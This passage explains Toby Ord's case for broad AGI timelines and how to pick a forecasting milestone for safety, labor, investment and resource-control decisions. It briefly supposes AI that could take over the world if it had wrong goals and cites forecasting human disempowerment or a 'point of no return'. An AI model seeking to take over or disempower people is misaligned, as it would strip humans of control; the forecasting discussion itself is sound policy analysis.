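Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly and plan for it, for instance by bringing ropes, but once they are climbing through thickening mist, they can't agree on when they entered it. A vague term like AGI can therefore be good enough for a forecast of the distant future but useless for one about the next three years.

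### Ord's case for broad forecasts

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and nobody has a good enough reason to be sure the others are wrong. Many experts are also very uncertain themselves, and a single date hides that uncertainty.

Ord uses as an example Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI, which has the 2030 median shown in the table above. The single most likely year in that forecast is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculates that this gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being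 wrong.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

One objection to Ord's advice is that experts who name different dates may mean different events. If half of them say 2030 for automated AI research and half say 2050 for automated work, combining their answers produces a broad forecast that describes neither event. The objection doesn't apply to the remote-work question, because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question and their answers still spanned 36 years. Ord's advice therefore holds up well for any one milestone, but people should apply it to each milestone separately.

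A forecast can also be broad for the date of a milestone but narrow for the interval before the next one. Someone could have no idea whether AI research will be automated in 2028 or 2058 and still be confident that superintelligence would follow within two years. They would want to prepare for both dates, but wouldn't count on having a decade between the two milestones.

### Which milestone suits which decision

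Ord suggests choosing a milestone to suit the decision being made. He focuses on the point at which AI changes the world dramatically, because most plans need to produce results before then. His examples include AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. But these could be decades apart, so even this choice is too general for many purposes. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants in policy exercises in 2024 made dramatically different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have.

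| Decision | Milestone to forecast |
|---|---|
| When safety methods must be ready | AI could do nearly all the research at a leading company |
| When to expand benefits and retraining | AI is in fact doing a large share of the work in an occupation |
| Whether to build a data center | Customers pay enough for AI to cover its cost |
| When to agree on rules for space and unclaimed resources | Industry anywhere can multiply without many human workers |

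**Safety work.** A dangerous ability can do harm before the company that developed it releases it, so safety researchers need the earliest date in this list. They should also consider the early part of the forecast, not only the median, because a safeguard ready at the median date has a 50% chance of being late. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* includes an argument for forecasting human disempowerment itself, or a "point of no return" before it, because a catastrophe could happen before AI meets any definition of AGI. Those dates would be more relevant, but people might not recognize a point of no return even after passing it.

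Slower projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five. The book therefore has about a four-in-five chance of having an effect before transformative AI arrives.

**Labor policy.** A ministry of labor needs to know when AI will take over work, and the date when AI becomes able to do that work may be a poor guide. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave median forecasts of the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 of 55% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow, compared with 62.6% in 2025. If they are right, even AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 would lower the share by only about four points more than slow progress would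 by 2050.

Sarma and colleagues point out that labor policy can respond to changes in the job market as they appear. That works for unemployment benefits, which a government can raise within months, but much less well for medical schools, whose new students may not finish training for a decade or more.

**Investment.** Investors can be right about when AI will be ready and still lose money if customers arrive later than expected. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 10% interest to build a data center and pays nothing back until customers arrive. If they arrive two years after the AI is ready, the company owes about $12 billion. If they take twelve years, it owes about $31 billion and its chips are long out of date. For this investment, the date of automated AI research matters less than the time between that date and large sales.

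**Long-term control of resources.** The thousandfold rise in energy use is a late milestone for people who care about who will own the solar system, because somebody will probably have claimed most of what matters by then. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* recommends a much earlier one, the first year in which world energy use is at least 30% above its previous record. If energy use then kept growing by 30% a year, the thousandfold rise would still be about 26 years away.

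Even the 30% milestone may come too late for negotiators, because a small region or a project in space could be growing explosively while total world growth still looked normal. Countries that want a say in dividing these resources would need an agreement before that growth started, while none of them knew who would be ahead.
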